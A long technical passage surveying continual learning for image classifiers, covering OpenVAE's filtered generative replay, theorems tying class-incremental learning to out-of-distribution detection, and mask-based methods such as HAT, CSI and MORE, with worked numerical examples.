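Mundt and colleagues measured the decay on MNIST, adding the digits in pairs. With unfiltered replay, accuracy on the first pair, 0 and 1, was 97.3% after the second task, 87.7% after the third, 54.7% after the fourth and 19.9% after the fifth. Accuracy on the newest pair stayed at 99% or above, so the model could still learn new digits.

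The chain of copies can persist even when the generator and classifier are separate networks. In *Continual Learning of New Sound Classes using Generative Replay* (2019), the old generator supplies examples to both the new generator and the new classifier. Variational generative replay (VGR) breaks the chain by keeping a separate generator for each task, but its storage grows with every task. *Expert Routing with Synthetic Data for Continual Learning* (2024) returns to the same pretrained generator each time instead of retraining the latest one on its own noisy output. For labelling errors, *Continual Learning* (2020) recommends a generator that takes a class as input and produces an image of that class, so a classifier doesn't have to label the image afterwards.

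### Rejecting codes before decoding them

OpenVAE uses a single model and still involves the copying, but it removes bad codes before they become images. It draws z from the prior as before and computes the outlier probability ω(z) from the Weibull curves fitted after the previous task. It discards any code whose ω(z) exceeds the rejection threshold and passes the rest to the decoder and classifier. The same formula flags unknown inputs, except that z then comes from encoding an image.

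Mundt and colleagues set the replay threshold at 0.01 and got almost the same results with 0.05. In the invented cat class, a code at distance 0.08 has an outlier probability of about 0.09. The replay filter discards it, although a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would treat a photograph with that code as a known cat. The replay boundary is about 0.06 from the class mean, compared with about 0.13 for the detector. It makes sense to be stricter in replay because a discarded code only requires another draw, while rejecting a photograph of a real cat gives the user a wrong answer.

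At such a strict threshold, the absolute value that the paper puts around d − τ would make the filter discard the most typical cat. A code exactly at the cat mean would score 0.22 and be rejected, and the filter would keep only codes at distances between 0.04 and 0.06. A reimplementation should set the outlier probability to zero below the location.

Checking a code takes little computation, and the more demanding decoder runs only on accepted codes, so Mundt and colleagues consider the added computation almost negligible. Whether it is depends on how often the filter accepts a draw. In 60 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so their cosine distance is about 1. If a class accepted every code within a cosine distance of 0.5 from its mean, only about one draw in 50,000 would qualify, and a tighter boundary would accept even fewer.

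### Accuracy with and without the filter

Mundt and colleagues measured forgetting in class-incremental learning by dividing each of three datasets into five tasks of two classes. They used a small network with two hidden layers, a much deeper "wide residual" network, and a version of the deeper network with an autoregressive decoder, which generates an image pixel by pixel, basing each pixel on the code and the earlier pixels. The table shows final accuracy on all ten classes. The replay results are averages over five runs, and the rows for real data give the upper bound, obtained by keeping all earlier data.

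| Network | Old-class data | MNIST | FashionMNIST | AudioMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-layer | unfiltered replay | 60.9% | 62.7% | 69.8% |
| Two-layer | filtered replay | 87.3% | 66.1% | 81.8% |
| Two-layer | all real data | 98.8% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| Wide residual | unfiltered replay | 64.3% | 58.8% | 81.5% |
| Wide residual | filtered replay | 93.2% | 69.9% | 87.7% |
| Wide residual | all real data | 99.3% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
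| Autoregressive | unfiltered replay | 83.6% | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| Autoregressive | filtered replay | 96.8% | 80.9% | 90.2% |

The filter helped in all nine comparisons, by 3 to 29 points. On MNIST with the wide residual network, it raised final accuracy on the digits 0 and 1 from 19.9% to 92.5%, while accuracy on the newest digits stayed at 99%, so the gain came from less forgetting, as intended. Without the filter, the autoregressive version did 18 points worse on spoken digits than the ordinary wide residual network, which shows that a better decoder did not remove the need for better codes. Even with the filter, the best result on clothing was 8 points below the upper bound.

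On spoken digits, learning new classes sometimes improved accuracy on old ones. With the filtered wide residual network, overall accuracy rose from 85.6% after the fourth task to 87.7% after the fifth. The fifth task's own accuracy was 89.5%, so accuracy on the first four must have risen by nearly 2 points. Mundt and colleagues attribute such gains to sharing one set of features across all tasks. The unfiltered model improved in the same way, so the filter did not cause the gains.

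Most other methods that store no old examples did worse. EWC, the weight-penalty method, scored 55.8% on MNIST, 24.5% on clothing and 20.5% on spoken digits. Variational continual learning, which carries forward a probability distribution over the network's weights, scored 72.3% on MNIST and 32.6% on clothing. VGR, which uses separate generators, scored 92.2% on MNIST and 79.1% on clothing, and only the autoregressive OpenVAE beat it on both.

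Deep generative replay, which trains a classifier and a separate generator, compares better with filtered OpenVAE than the published table suggests. The table lists its MNIST accuracy as 75.5%, a figure taken from another paper. In the preprint, Mundt and colleagues report their own runs of the method, which scored 89.7% with the two-layer network and 96.6% with the wide residual network, ahead of filtered OpenVAE in both cases. On clothing images, it was 2 points ahead with the two-layer network and 7 points behind with the wide residual network. On spoken digits, it scored below 50%.

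These separate models had no filter, and on MNIST they had less need for one than OpenVAE did. Mundt and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVAE's classifier also shapes the latent space, which increases the mismatch between the prior and the real codes. The classifier opens gaps between the classes, and samples from the prior fall into them. Part of the filter's benefit may therefore come from correcting a problem caused by combining classification and generation in one network.

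### Whole datasets and flower photographs

The preprint also describes a test in which each task adds a whole dataset of ten classes. When the wide residual network learned clothing, then handwritten digits, then spoken digits, the filter raised final accuracy from 81.1% to 91.1%, slightly below the 91.8% reached by the separate models. The upper bound was 95.0%. In the reverse order, the filter raised accuracy from 89.5% to 94.1%, compared with 87.7% for the separate models and an upper bound of 94.9%. With three tasks, the first dataset goes through two rounds of copying instead of four, which may help explain why OpenVAE came so close to the upper bound here.

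Mundt and colleagues also tested the filter on larger images, using 256-by-256-pixel photographs of five kinds of flower. Each task added one kind, with fewer than 100 photographs. The filter improved all three decoders they tested. The best results came from introspective training, in which the encoder learns to distinguish generated images from real ones and the decoder learns to make them harder to distinguish. Accuracy stayed near the upper bound and dropped only after several rounds of replay.

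The autoregressive decoder, which had done best on small images, did much worse on flowers. Its first replayed images were coherent, but they became noisier with each round. Mundt and colleagues suspect that the decoder forgot how distant pixels in the old classes depend on one another and applied its conditioning mainly to the new classes. The filter cannot prevent this because it checks only the code, while each pixel the decoder produces also depends on earlier pixels. One bad pixel can therefore spoil later ones, and a flower image has more than 80 times as many pixels as a 28-by-28 digit. The evidence for this decline is thin, since the preprint reports a single run, which took three weeks on several processors.

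The plain decoder generated images of flowers that were blurry from the start and became blurrier, but the classifier stayed accurate. Mundt and colleagues had randomly blurred some of the training photographs and trained the model to reconstruct the sharp originals, so the encoder learned to handle blurry images. Without this step, final accuracy fell by up to 15%.

### What a strict filter discards

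Each class's Weibull curve is fitted to the largest 5% of distances, so if the curve fits well, a threshold of 0.01 excludes nearly all of them. Replay then omits the part of latent space that holds about 5% of the correctly classified examples. It may also omit regions occupied by misclassified examples, which are not used in the fit. For cats, replay might leave out hairless breeds or animals photographed from behind. Later training would then do nothing to keep the model classifying these as cats, and average accuracy would barely fall if it stopped doing so, because such images are rare in the test set too.

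The accepted codes still follow the prior instead of the real data. In the one-dimensional example, a filter that accepts codes within 1 of either cluster's centre would keep dog codes averaging about 1.5, while the real dogs average 2, because values closer to 0 are more likely under the prior. In 60 dimensions, an accepted region also has far more room near its edge than near its middle. With a boundary at cosine distance 0.5, more than 99% of accepted codes would lie between 0.4 and 0.5. Replay could then include too few typical cats as well as too few unusual ones. This may be one reason to use a strict threshold, which at least moves the edge closer to the typical examples.

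A good code also does not guarantee a good image. In *Looking through the past*, Khan, Cygert and colleagues (2023) found that examples generated by variational autoencoders can land far from the originals when the encoder maps them back into latent space. They added training terms that bring the two closer together. OpenVAE could instead encode each generated image and apply its filter again, though it would then discard some images it had already decoded.

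In a study of detecting faked faces, *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025) found that 500 generated replay images per earlier task were more varied, on three measures, than the same number of stored images. But *When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) warns that replay can collapse to a narrow region if the generator has a biased or incomplete record of a task. Comparing the features of replayed images with those of real images held back for testing would reveal such a collapse.

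Some newer filters select directly for variety. *Learning to Curate What You Generate for Generalizable Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Yin, Na and colleagues, 2026) starts with only five labelled images of each new class and uses a frozen image generator to produce 200 candidates per class. ItIt keeps the best 50, based on how well each candidate matches its class name, how close it is to the class's mean feature, and how much it differs from similar candidates. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, this method beat random selection and two existing selection methods. Adding the selected images raised average accuracy from 74.1% to 79.0%, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more images. The best results came from a very selective setting, which suggests that unreliable images were a bigger problem than too little variety.

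### Filtering the output of frozen generators

Filtering has less to correct when the generator is never retrained, because the generator doesn't learn from its own flawed images. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) presents the DREAM system, which replays old classes by giving stored descriptions of their images to a frozen text-to-image model. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, removing poor or mismatched generated images raised the average accuracy across all training stages from 68.7% to 69.7%. With an older generator, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 68.8%.

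DREAM had a much larger problem, because during training every image of an old class is synthetic and every real photograph shows a new class. The classifier can therefore learn to associate real photographs with new classes, and at test time it assigns real photographs of old classes to the latest task. Replay without a correction for this reached only 33.3% accuracy. DREAM has both real and generated images of the new classes, so it can estimate how they differ and suppress most of that difference in the features. Together with a step that aligns generated images with real ones, this raised accuracy to 69.7%. Joint training on all the data reached 70.5%, and the best method with stored examples in the same comparison reached 70.0%.

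OpenVAE has the same imbalance between generated old images and real new ones, and its density filter does not address it. The benefit of training on blurred flowers fits this explanation, because an encoder that ignores blur cannot use it to assign a flower to an old class.

DREAM and the selector by Yin and colleagues both choose among generated images, but neither uses its selection rule to reject unknown inputs at test time. These later methods therefore lack the link between filtering and open set recognition that motivated OpenVAE.

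### One boundary, two separate experiments

A plot in the preprint provides some direct support for that link. Mundt and colleagues trained a model with a two-dimensional latent space on clothing, then encoded spoken digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, which it had not been trained on. Most of these unknown inputs landed in a central cluster, away from the clothing classes. The prior is densest at the centre, so they seem to have landed roughly where unfiltered replay would draw many of its ambiguous codes. A boundary that excludes this region would help both to reject unknown inputs and to keep ambiguous samples out of replay.

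The main results do not test the two uses together, because the models that learned in sequence were tested only on known classes. Mundt and colleagues say they wanted each part to be comparable with existing work, and knew of no other method that both classified well in continual learning and recognised unknown data reliably. They also argue that existing continual learning methods would fail immediately if unknown inputs were added to the usual benchmarks.

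These are good reasons to publish separate comparisons, but they did not prevent a joint test of OpenVAE alone. The replay filter needs a fitted boundary after every task, so the detector was already available at each step. Running it on the digits from later tasks would have required no extra training.

Mundt and colleagues also left out methods that store real examples. They regard storage as an addition that OpenVAE could use too, and note that results improve with the amount stored, until a buffer holding the whole dataset matches the upper bound. Leaving storage out isolates the effect of the filter, and where privacy rules forbid keeping data, a comparison with these methods hardly matters. Where storage is allowed, a user has to decide how to use limited memory, and a decoder takes up memory too. They acknowledge that the wide residual network is similar in scale to MNIST and that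 storing the whole dataset might take fewer resources than training such a decoder. A comparison at equal memory would have shown whether filtered replay was worth the resources it uses.

A joint test matters because the two uses of the boundary could conflict. Suppose OpenVAE learns trucks and then refits the cat boundary to generated cats, all produced from codes within 0.06 of the old mean. If the encoder maps these images back to similar distances, the new boundary will lie close to 0.06. The detector may then reject a real cat at 0.08 that it accepted before, and further rounds could shrink the accepted region again. Poor images could instead scatter the codes so widely that the new boundary admits more unknown inputs. Neither change would show up in the accuracy figures, because in those tests the classifier assigned every image to a known class.

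## Why learning classes in sequence depends on detecting unknowns

Mundt and colleagues connected unknown detection and forgetting through the latent space of one kind of model. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, found a connection that holds for any classifier trained in sequence. To choose the right task for an image, the classifier has to recognise which images do not belong to each task.

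### Splitting one probability into two

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier has learned a second task, trucks and buses, and now receives a photograph of a cat. The photograph can show a cat only if it belongs to the first task. The probability of "cat" is therefore the probability of the first task, multiplied by the probability of "cat" within that task. For class j of task k and an input x,

P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | task k, x) × P(task k | x)

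The first factor is within-task prediction and the second is task prediction. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 within the first task and gives the first task a probability of 0.6, then the overall probability of "cat" is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The probability of "dog" is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the remaining 0.40 is divided between "truck" and "bus".

This is the chain rule of probability, plus two assumptions that Kim and colleagues take from the definition of class-incremental learning. No input belongs to two classes of the same task, and no input belongs to two tasks. A photograph of a dog in a truck would break the second assumption if dogs and trucks were in different tasks. Training data that overlaps between tasks need not break it. If the first dataset contains dogs, cats and tigers and the second contains dogs, computers and cars, they treat the new dog images as extra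 data for the first task. A task may also consist of a single class, in which case within-task prediction is always certain and only the task has to be predicted.

They measure performance by cross-entropy, which for a single input is −log of the probability given to the right answer. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

H_CIL(x) = H_WP(x) + H_TP(x)

Here H_CIL is the class-incremental loss, H_WP the within-task loss and H_TP the task-prediction loss. In the example, −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and −ln 0.6 = 0.511, which add up to 0.616, or −ln 0.54. By Theorem 1, if H_TP(x) ≤ δ and H_WP(x) ≤ ε, then H_CIL(x) ≤ ε + δ. The proof takes −log of both sides of the decomposition and substitutes the two bounds. A corollary extends the result to the average loss over all inputs.

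In the example, perfect within-task prediction would lower the total loss from 0.616 to only 0.511, while perfect task prediction would lower it to 0.105. Task-incremental learning removes the task-prediction loss because the model receives the task's identity with each image.

### From detectors to a choice of task

Each task can have its own unknown detector. The detector for task k outputs a probability P′_k(x) that x belongs to task k, and images from every other task count as unknown. Its loss H_OOD,k(x) is −log P′_k(x) if x belongs to task k and −log(1 − P′_k(x)) otherwise. The detectors' outputs for the same x need not sum to one.

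Theorem 2 bounds the task-prediction loss in terms of the detector losses, and vice versa. X_k is the set of inputs of task k, and 1[x ∈ X_k] is 1 if x belongs to task k and 0 otherwise.

- If H_TP(x) ≤ δ, and each detector uses the task probability as its output, then H_OOD,k(x) ≤ δ for every task k.
- If H_OOD,k(x) ≤ δ_k for every task k, and the detector outputs divided by their total serve as the task probabilities, then H_TP(x) ≤ (Σ_k 1[x ∈ X_k] e^(δ_k)) × (Σ_k (1 − e^(−δ_k))).

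The proof of the first part compares the loss of each task's detector with H_TP(x). For the right task, the two are equal. For any other task, the probability of "not this task" includes all the probability of the right task, so it is at least as large, and the detector's loss is at most H_TP(x).

The second part assumes that the losses stay within their limits. Then the right task's detector outputs at least e^(−δ_k) and every other detector outputs at most 1 − e^(−δ_k), where δ_k is each task's own limit. These output bounds give a minimum for the right task's share of the total. Taking −log of that minimum gives log(1 + t), where t is the product in the theorem. Since log(1 + t) never exceeds t, the bound follows.

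Suppose the first detector scores the cat photograph 0.9 and the second wrongly scores it 0.6. Dividing 0.9 by the total of 1.5 gives the first task a probability of 60%, as before. The detector losses are −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and −ln 0.4 = 0.916. The task-prediction loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.511, which is below the theorem's limit of (1/0.9) × (0.1 + 0.6) = 0.778.

Theorem 3 combines the two results. If H_OOD,k(x) ≤ δ_k for every task and H_WP(x) ≤ ε, then

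H_CIL(x) ≤ ε + (Σ_k 1[x ∈ X_k] e^(δ_k)) × (Σ_k (1 − e^(−δ_k)))

For the cat, the limit is 0.105 + 0.778 = 0.883, and the actual loss is 0.616.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the task-prediction loss and the sum of the detector losses are equivalent up to a constant factor. The sum matters because a long sequence has many detectors. Suppose every detector gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. With two tasks, the right task gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. With ten tasks, the detectors for the nine wrong tasks each contribute 0.1, and the right task gets only 50%. With a hundred tasks, it gets 8%. The detectors have to improve as tasks accumulate to keep task prediction equally good.

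### Reading detectors off a finished classifier

Theorems 1 and 3 show that good within-task prediction and good detection are sufficient for good class-incremental learning, and Theorem 4 shows that they are also necessary. Theorem 4 states that if H_CIL(x) ≤ η, then there exist a within-task predictor with H_WP(x) ≤ η, a task predictor with H_TP(x) ≤ η, and a detector for each task with H_OOD,k(x) ≤ η.

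The proof builds all three from the classifier's own class probabilities. Adding the probabilities of cat and dog gives the first task a probability of 0.60. This can't be less than the 0.54 for cat alone, so the task-prediction loss is no greater than the class-incremental loss. Using the task probabilities as detectors then gives the third result, by the first part of Theorem 2. For within-task prediction, the published proof reuses the overall class probability of 0.54, so the probabilities of cat and dog sum to 0.60 instead of 1. Dividing them by 0.60 corrects this and can only lower the loss, so the theorem still holds.

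Detection is therefore necessary only in the sense that if no possible detector could achieve a loss of η, no classifier could either. A designer can still train a classifier without thinking about detection, and if its loss is low enough, its outputs will serve as detectors. Kim and colleagues show that the usual rule of choosing the class with the highest score is a limiting case of their formula. The theorem sets a standard for how well the finished model must separate the tasks, but it does not show that methods from unknown detection are the only way to meet it.

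In the theory's terms, weight penalties struggle in class-incremental learning because they leave task prediction weak. Replaying stored images helps because each new task's classifier can learn to reject them. But Kim and colleagues point out that the model learns the earliest tasks before it sees any images from later ones.

### Unknown to one task or unknown to all

In these theorems, every "unknown" image belongs to another task the model has learned. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) call this closed-world detection in *Open-World Continual Learning*, which extends the theory. Open-world detection also covers classes the model has never learned. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the same distinction between detecting inputs unknown to one task, which helps to choose the task, and detecting inputs unknown to the whole system, which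 catches new kinds of input.

Detectors that work well in a closed world can fail on an unknown object such as a chair. The detectors in the first part of Theorem 2 are task probabilities, which sum to one, so with two tasks at least one detector must give the chair 50% or more. Separately trained detectors can do better, for instance by giving the chair scores of 0.02 and 0.01. But dividing each score by their total discards the overall level of the scores, as softmax does. The scores become 67% and 33%, and the chair is treated as probably a cat or a dog.

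The extended paper solves this by adding an extra task with a single class, "unknown". Its score is the product of all the detectors' rejection probabilities, Π_k (1 − P′_k). With Z standing for the sum of all the scores,

Z = Σ_k P′_k + Π_k (1 − P′_k)

P(task k | x) = P′_k / Z

P(unknown | x) = Π_k (1 − P′_k) / Z

For the chair, the product is 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.970, and "unknown" gets a probability of 97%. For the cat, the detectors output 0.9 and 0.6, so the product is only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and adding the "unknown" option lowers the first task's probability only slightly, from 60% to 58%.

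Theorems 1 and 4 carry over once the extra task is included. Theorem 2 becomes Corollary 2, whose first part again limits every detector's loss to δ. For the second part, the detectors must also have losses of at most δ_k on inputs from classes never learned. The open-world task-prediction loss H_TP+(x) is then no greater than the larger of these two expressions:

(Σ_k 1[x ∈ X_k] e^(δ_k)) × (Σ_k (1 + 1[x ∈ X_k]) (1 − e^(−δ_k)))

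Π_k e^(δ_k) × Σ_k (1 − e^(−δ_k))

The first expression covers inputs from learned classes. It is the old bound with the right task's term counted twice, because the "unknown" option adds its score to the total, and that score can't exceed the right detector's probability of rejecting the input. The second expression covers all other inputs. For these, each detector outputs at most 1 − e^(−δ_k), so the product of the rejection probabilities is at least Π_k e^(−δ_k). The loss is therefore at most the sum of the outputs divided by this product. For the chair, this bound is 0.0309 and the actual loss is 0.0305.

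All of this depends on the detectors having low losses on inputs from unlearned classes, which nobody can check in advance because no such images are available. Kim and colleagues state that open-world detection implies closed-world detection but not the reverse, so ordinary class-incremental learning requires only the closed-world kind. A detector could separate cats and dogs from trucks and buses perfectly by detecting fur, but it would also accept a fox. If the cat-and-dog detector gave the fox a score of 0.8 and the truck-and-bus detector gave it 0.05, the formula would give the fox a 77% probability of belonging to the cat-and-dog task and only an 18% probability of being unknown.

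The extended paper's measurements show that accuracy and the ability to detect unknowns can diverge. Kim and colleagues ran 13 existing continual learning methods on the same pretrained network, over five task sequences, and treated the classes of later tasks as unknown until the model learned them. The four least accurate methods were also the four worst at detection. But among the other nine, MUC had the lowest final accuracy, 58.8%, and the highest AUROC, 81.0%. PASS, the most accurate of the nine at 68.3%, had an AUROC of 78.3%. The comparison is a little uneven because accuracy was measured at the end of the sequence, while AUROC was averaged over the earlier steps.

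The benchmark *OpenCIL* (2024) separates the detection of unknowns from accuracy on the learned classes. It attaches detectors to finished class-incremental models and keeps the models frozen, so detection can change while accuracy stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) tested a replacement for the usual linear classifier. The replacement strongly resisted forgetting, but it improved the detection of unknowns much less than it improved accuracy.

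### What the theorems leave to the designer

The theorems apply to a trained model, regardless of how it was trained. In their 2022 paper, Kim and colleagues say that the theory specifies what to achieve but "gives no guidance on how to do it". The bound has no separate term for forgetting. If learning trucks damages the cat-and-dog detector, the detector's loss and the bound both rise, but nothing in the theory prevents the damage. Kim and colleagues' systems therefore combine an unknown detector with a separate, existing method that protects each task's parameters.

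In the density argument behind OpenVAE, the boundary reduces forgetting directly by selecting what the model rehearses, but the evidence for this comes from experiments on one kind of model. Kim and colleagues prove a result that covers any trained classifier, including OpenVAE, but in their account detection only helps to choose among the learned tasks and does not protect any of them from being forgotten. They also require a detector for each task, whereas OpenVAE uses a single test for whether an image lies outside everything it has learned.

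Another gap is that the theorems use losses, while researchers usually report accuracy or AUROC. A class-incremental loss below ln 2, or 0.693, guarantees a correct answer, because the right class then has more than half of the probability. But a correct answer doesn't guarantee a loss that low, because a class can have the highest probability with only 30%. AUROC is even less closely tied to the loss, because it compares scores from the same detector, while task prediction compares scores from different ones. Suppose a detector for cats and dogs gives them 0.3 and all other images 0.1, and a detector for trucks and buses gives them 0.9 and all other images 0.6. Both have an AUROC of 100%, but every cat and dog gets 0.3 from its own detector and 0.6 from the other, so the system assigns them all to the task with trucks and buses. Kim and colleagues recognise this problem, and some of their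 systems use stored examples to put the outputs on a common scale.

To support Theorem 3, Kim and colleagues tested whether closed-world AUROC and accuracy moved together when they applied ODIN to trained models. ODIN is a detection method that rescales the scores and slightly alters the input image. In the extended paper, with CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the two measures moved in the same direction for 12 of 13 methods. The exception was the distillation method LwF, whose AUROC fell from 88.3% to 87.1% while its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to LwF's strong bias towards recent tasks, which ODIN's rescaling happens to reduce.

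The results in their appendix are less consistent. Across four other task sequences, AUROC and accuracy moved in opposite directions in 13 of 52 cases, only four of which involved LwF. HAL, a replay method, lost 10 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10 but gained 12 points of accuracy.

Methods with similar AUROC can also differ widely in accuracy. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the replay method A-GEM and the parameter-masking method HAT had AUROCs of 78.0% and 77.7%, but accuracies of 9.3% and 41.1%. Part of the gap comes from within-task prediction, where A-GEM scored 58.9% and HAT 84.0%. But even among the images that each method could classify correctly within the right task, A-GEM found the right class overall for about 16% and HAT for about 49%. A-GEM evidently had trouble with the comparison between tasks, which AUROC does not measure. These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns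 losses, but they do show that a better AUROC is an unreliable sign of a better class-incremental classifier.

Published criticism has focused on how to use the decomposition, which remains in use. *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025) adopts it but argues that building separate models with traditional unknown detection alone leaves the tasks isolated from one another. Its analysis stresses keeping different classes apart and the members of each class close together. *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) warns that similarity between tasks can make task prediction difficult. This can happen even when tasks do not overlap. If one task contains wolves and another contains huskies, every image belongs to exactly one task, but low detector losses may be very hard to reach.

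According to *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), the 2023 system HiDe-Prompt divides the problem further, into within-task, task-identity and task-adaptive prediction.

### Whether training can reach low losses

The 2022 theorems assume low losses but do not show that any training procedure can achieve them. Kim, Xiao and colleagues address this question in *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023). They call class-incremental learning learnable if one algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the training data grow, for every sequence of tasks whose inputs do not overlap.

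They first prove that learning each task well while it is the current one does not make the whole sequence learnable. They take a good classifier, squeeze every class score into the range from 0 to 1, and add the task's number to each score. The order of the classes within each task stays the same, so the classifier is as good as before on each task considered alone. But every score from the second task now exceeds every score from the first, and the classifier assigns all images to the latest task. More training data would not help. The network that labels every image "truck" has reached the same state through ordinary training.

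The positive result requires each task's model to also reject inputs from outside its task. In the proof, the models run in order. The first one that accepts an input determines its class, and an input that all of them reject counts as unknown. The final answer is wrong only if at least one model makes a mistake, so the total error can't exceed the sum of the individual errors. With T equally weighted tasks, the error bound is T times the bound for a single task, so 1% per task becomes 10% for ten tasks. This procedure depends on the order of the tasks. Storing some old examples and treating them as unknowns removes that dependence, but the factor of T remains.

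The proof assumes that the models learn new tasks without forgetting the old ones, that they have enough capacity to reach zero error, and that each detection problem is learnable. For learnability, Kim and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by Fang and colleagues that holds under a compatibility condition. The result therefore reduces learning a sequence to a series of detection problems, but it does not establish whether a detector can learn to reject an unknown class such as foxes.

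Preventing forgetting also takes memory, which does not appear in any of these bounds. Peng et al. (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, proved that any continual learner needs memory that grows linearly with the number of tasks. They also found an algorithm that needs much less memory, but it requires logarithmically many passes over the tasks.

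## Training one unknown detector for each task

Kim and colleagues derived a method from their theorems. The system protects each task's parameters from damage by later training. It trains each task's output layer, called a head, to classify that task's images and to recognise images that don't belong to the task. At test time, every head scores the image, and the system picks the class with the highest score. For example, if one head covers cats and dogs and another covers trucks and buses, both score a cat photograph, and the system answers "cat" if that class scores higher than "dog", "truck" and "bus".

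Earlier systems also predicted the task, but their heads were not trained to reject inputs. PR-Ent chose the task using the entropy of each head's prediction and reached 45.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. iTAML used a whole batch of test images, assuming they all came from the same task. When Kim and colleagues gave it one image at a time, its accuracy was only 33.5%.

### Masks that protect each task

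For the first part of the recipe, they used HAT (hard attention to the task), a 2018 method for task-incremental learning. HAT learns a mask for every task that switches units of a shared network on or off. For a given layer and task, the mask is

a = σ(s·e)

where e holds one learned number per unit, σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and s is a large constant. With s at 500, a learned number of 0.02 gives a mask value of 0.99995, and −0.02 gives 0.00005. The mask is therefore almost binary, but gradient descent can still adjust it. The network multiplies each layer's output by the mask, so a task uses only the units that its mask leaves on.

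When a new task arrives, HAT multiplies the gradient on the weight between units i and j of neighbouring layers by

1 − min(a_i, a_j)

where a_i and a_j are the largest mask values that any earlier task gave the two units. If cats and dogs use both units, the factor is 0 and the weight stays fixed. If they use only one, the weight can change freely, because the cat-and-dog mask blocks the signal through the other unit anyway. Training on trucks then leaves the cat-and-dog network's output unchanged.

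The truck task can still use the features learned for cats and dogs. HAT encourages this reuse with a penalty equal to λ times the share of previously unused units that the new task uses, so reusing an old unit adds no penalty.

Masks alone do not solve class-incremental learning, because HAT's usual training does not prepare the heads to compete with one another.

### Contrastive learning on rotated images

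To turn each head into a detector, Kim and colleagues replaced HAT's usual training with CSI (contrasting shifted instances), a detection method from 2020. CSI needs no outside examples of unknown images because it makes substitutes from the training data. For a batch of N images of cats and dogs, training works as follows:

1. Random flips, crops and colour changes produce two versions of each image, or 2N in all.
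2. CSI adds copies of each version turned by 90°, 180° and 270°, which makes 8N images.
3. Each orientation of a class counts as a class of its own, such as "cat turned by 90°", so two classes become eight.
4. The network learns to place images of the same class close together in its feature space and images of different classes far apart.
5. The network then stays fixed while a linear head learns to choose among the eight classes.

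Step 4 uses a contrastive loss. For an image x it is

L(x) = −(1/|P(x)|) Σ_(p in P(x)) log [ exp(z_x·z_p / τ) / Σ_(x′ ≠ x) exp(z_x·z_x′ / τ) ]

Here z_x is the image's feature vector scaled to length one, P(x) is the set of other images in the batch with the same class, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when x is more similar to its own class than to the rest of the batch.

An upright cat and an upside-down cat have the same fur and colours, so the network also has to learn about shape and layout to separate them. Like the decoder in OpenVAE, this extra task should make the network keep features that a plain classifier would discard.

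At test time, the system turns the photograph to all four orientations. It scores "cat" by averaging the upright photograph's score for "upright cat", the 90° photograph's score for "cat turned by 90°", and so on. It repeats this with every task's mask and head, then picks the class with the highest average.

CSI raised HAT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks from 41.1% to 63.3%, with no pretraining and no stored examples. The best replay baseline, DER++, reached 53.7% with 2,000 stored images. Within-task accuracy also rose, from 84.0% to 92.0%, but most of the overall gain came from better task prediction. Of the images that the correct task's head classified correctly, the share that the whole system also got right rose from about 49% to 69%. The average AUROC for distinguishing each task's images from other tasks' images rose from 77.7% to 84.5%.

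The gains were similar on other datasets, from 62.7% to 87.8% on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, and from 29.8% to 47.1% on ten tasks of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On handwritten digits, however, HAT with CSI reached 94.4%, below several older methods, which scored between 95% and 97%. Kim and colleagues also combined CSI with SupSup, which finds a separate subnetwork for each task inside a network whose weights never change. This combination scored 65.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than HAT with CSI.

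To check whether CSI's extra images gave it an unfair advantage over the baselines, Kim and colleagues applied the same augmentations to three strong replay methods in the extended paper. All three got worse, and the average accuracy of DER++ over five benchmarks fell from 46.5% to 18.4%. Kim and colleagues believe that the extra images cause more parameter updates and so more forgetting, which the masks prevent in their own system.

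Because the heads train separately, their scores also need a common scale. Kim and colleagues multiplied each head's scores by a number α_k and added another, β_k. They fitted both for each task on stored images, using the same buffer sizes as the replay methods. The correction raised accuracy from 45.7% to 51.7% on Tiny ImageNet in five tasks and from 63.3% to 65.2% on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. It made little difference for SupSup with CSI.

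### Stored examples as stand-ins for the unknown

MORE, which Kim, Liu and Ke introduced in 2022, makes more use of stored images. It starts from a small pretrained vision transformer that stays fixed. Inside each layer, MORE trains a small two-layer module called an adapter, and HAT's masks protect the adapters. Each head gets one extra output, "unknown". For a new task with N images and a buffer of M stored images from old tasks, Kim and colleagues minimise

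−(1/(M + N)) [ Σ_stored log p(unknown | x) + Σ_new log p(y | x) ]

MORE uses stored images from earlier tasks to train the new task's head to recognize unknowns. For example, a stored cat photograph trains the truck-and-bus head to output "unknown". Ordinary replay would use the same photograph to train the network to keep classifying it as "cat". MORE doesn't need this because its masks and separate heads already preserve what the system learned about cats.

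Each head's softmax includes an "unknown" output, which can't be chosen as the final prediction. If the truck-and-bus head gives a cat photograph 0.85 for "unknown", only 0.15 remains for "truck" and "bus" together, so the cat-and-dog head easily scores higher. Without the "unknown" output, the softmax would give at least 0.5 to either "truck" or "bus".

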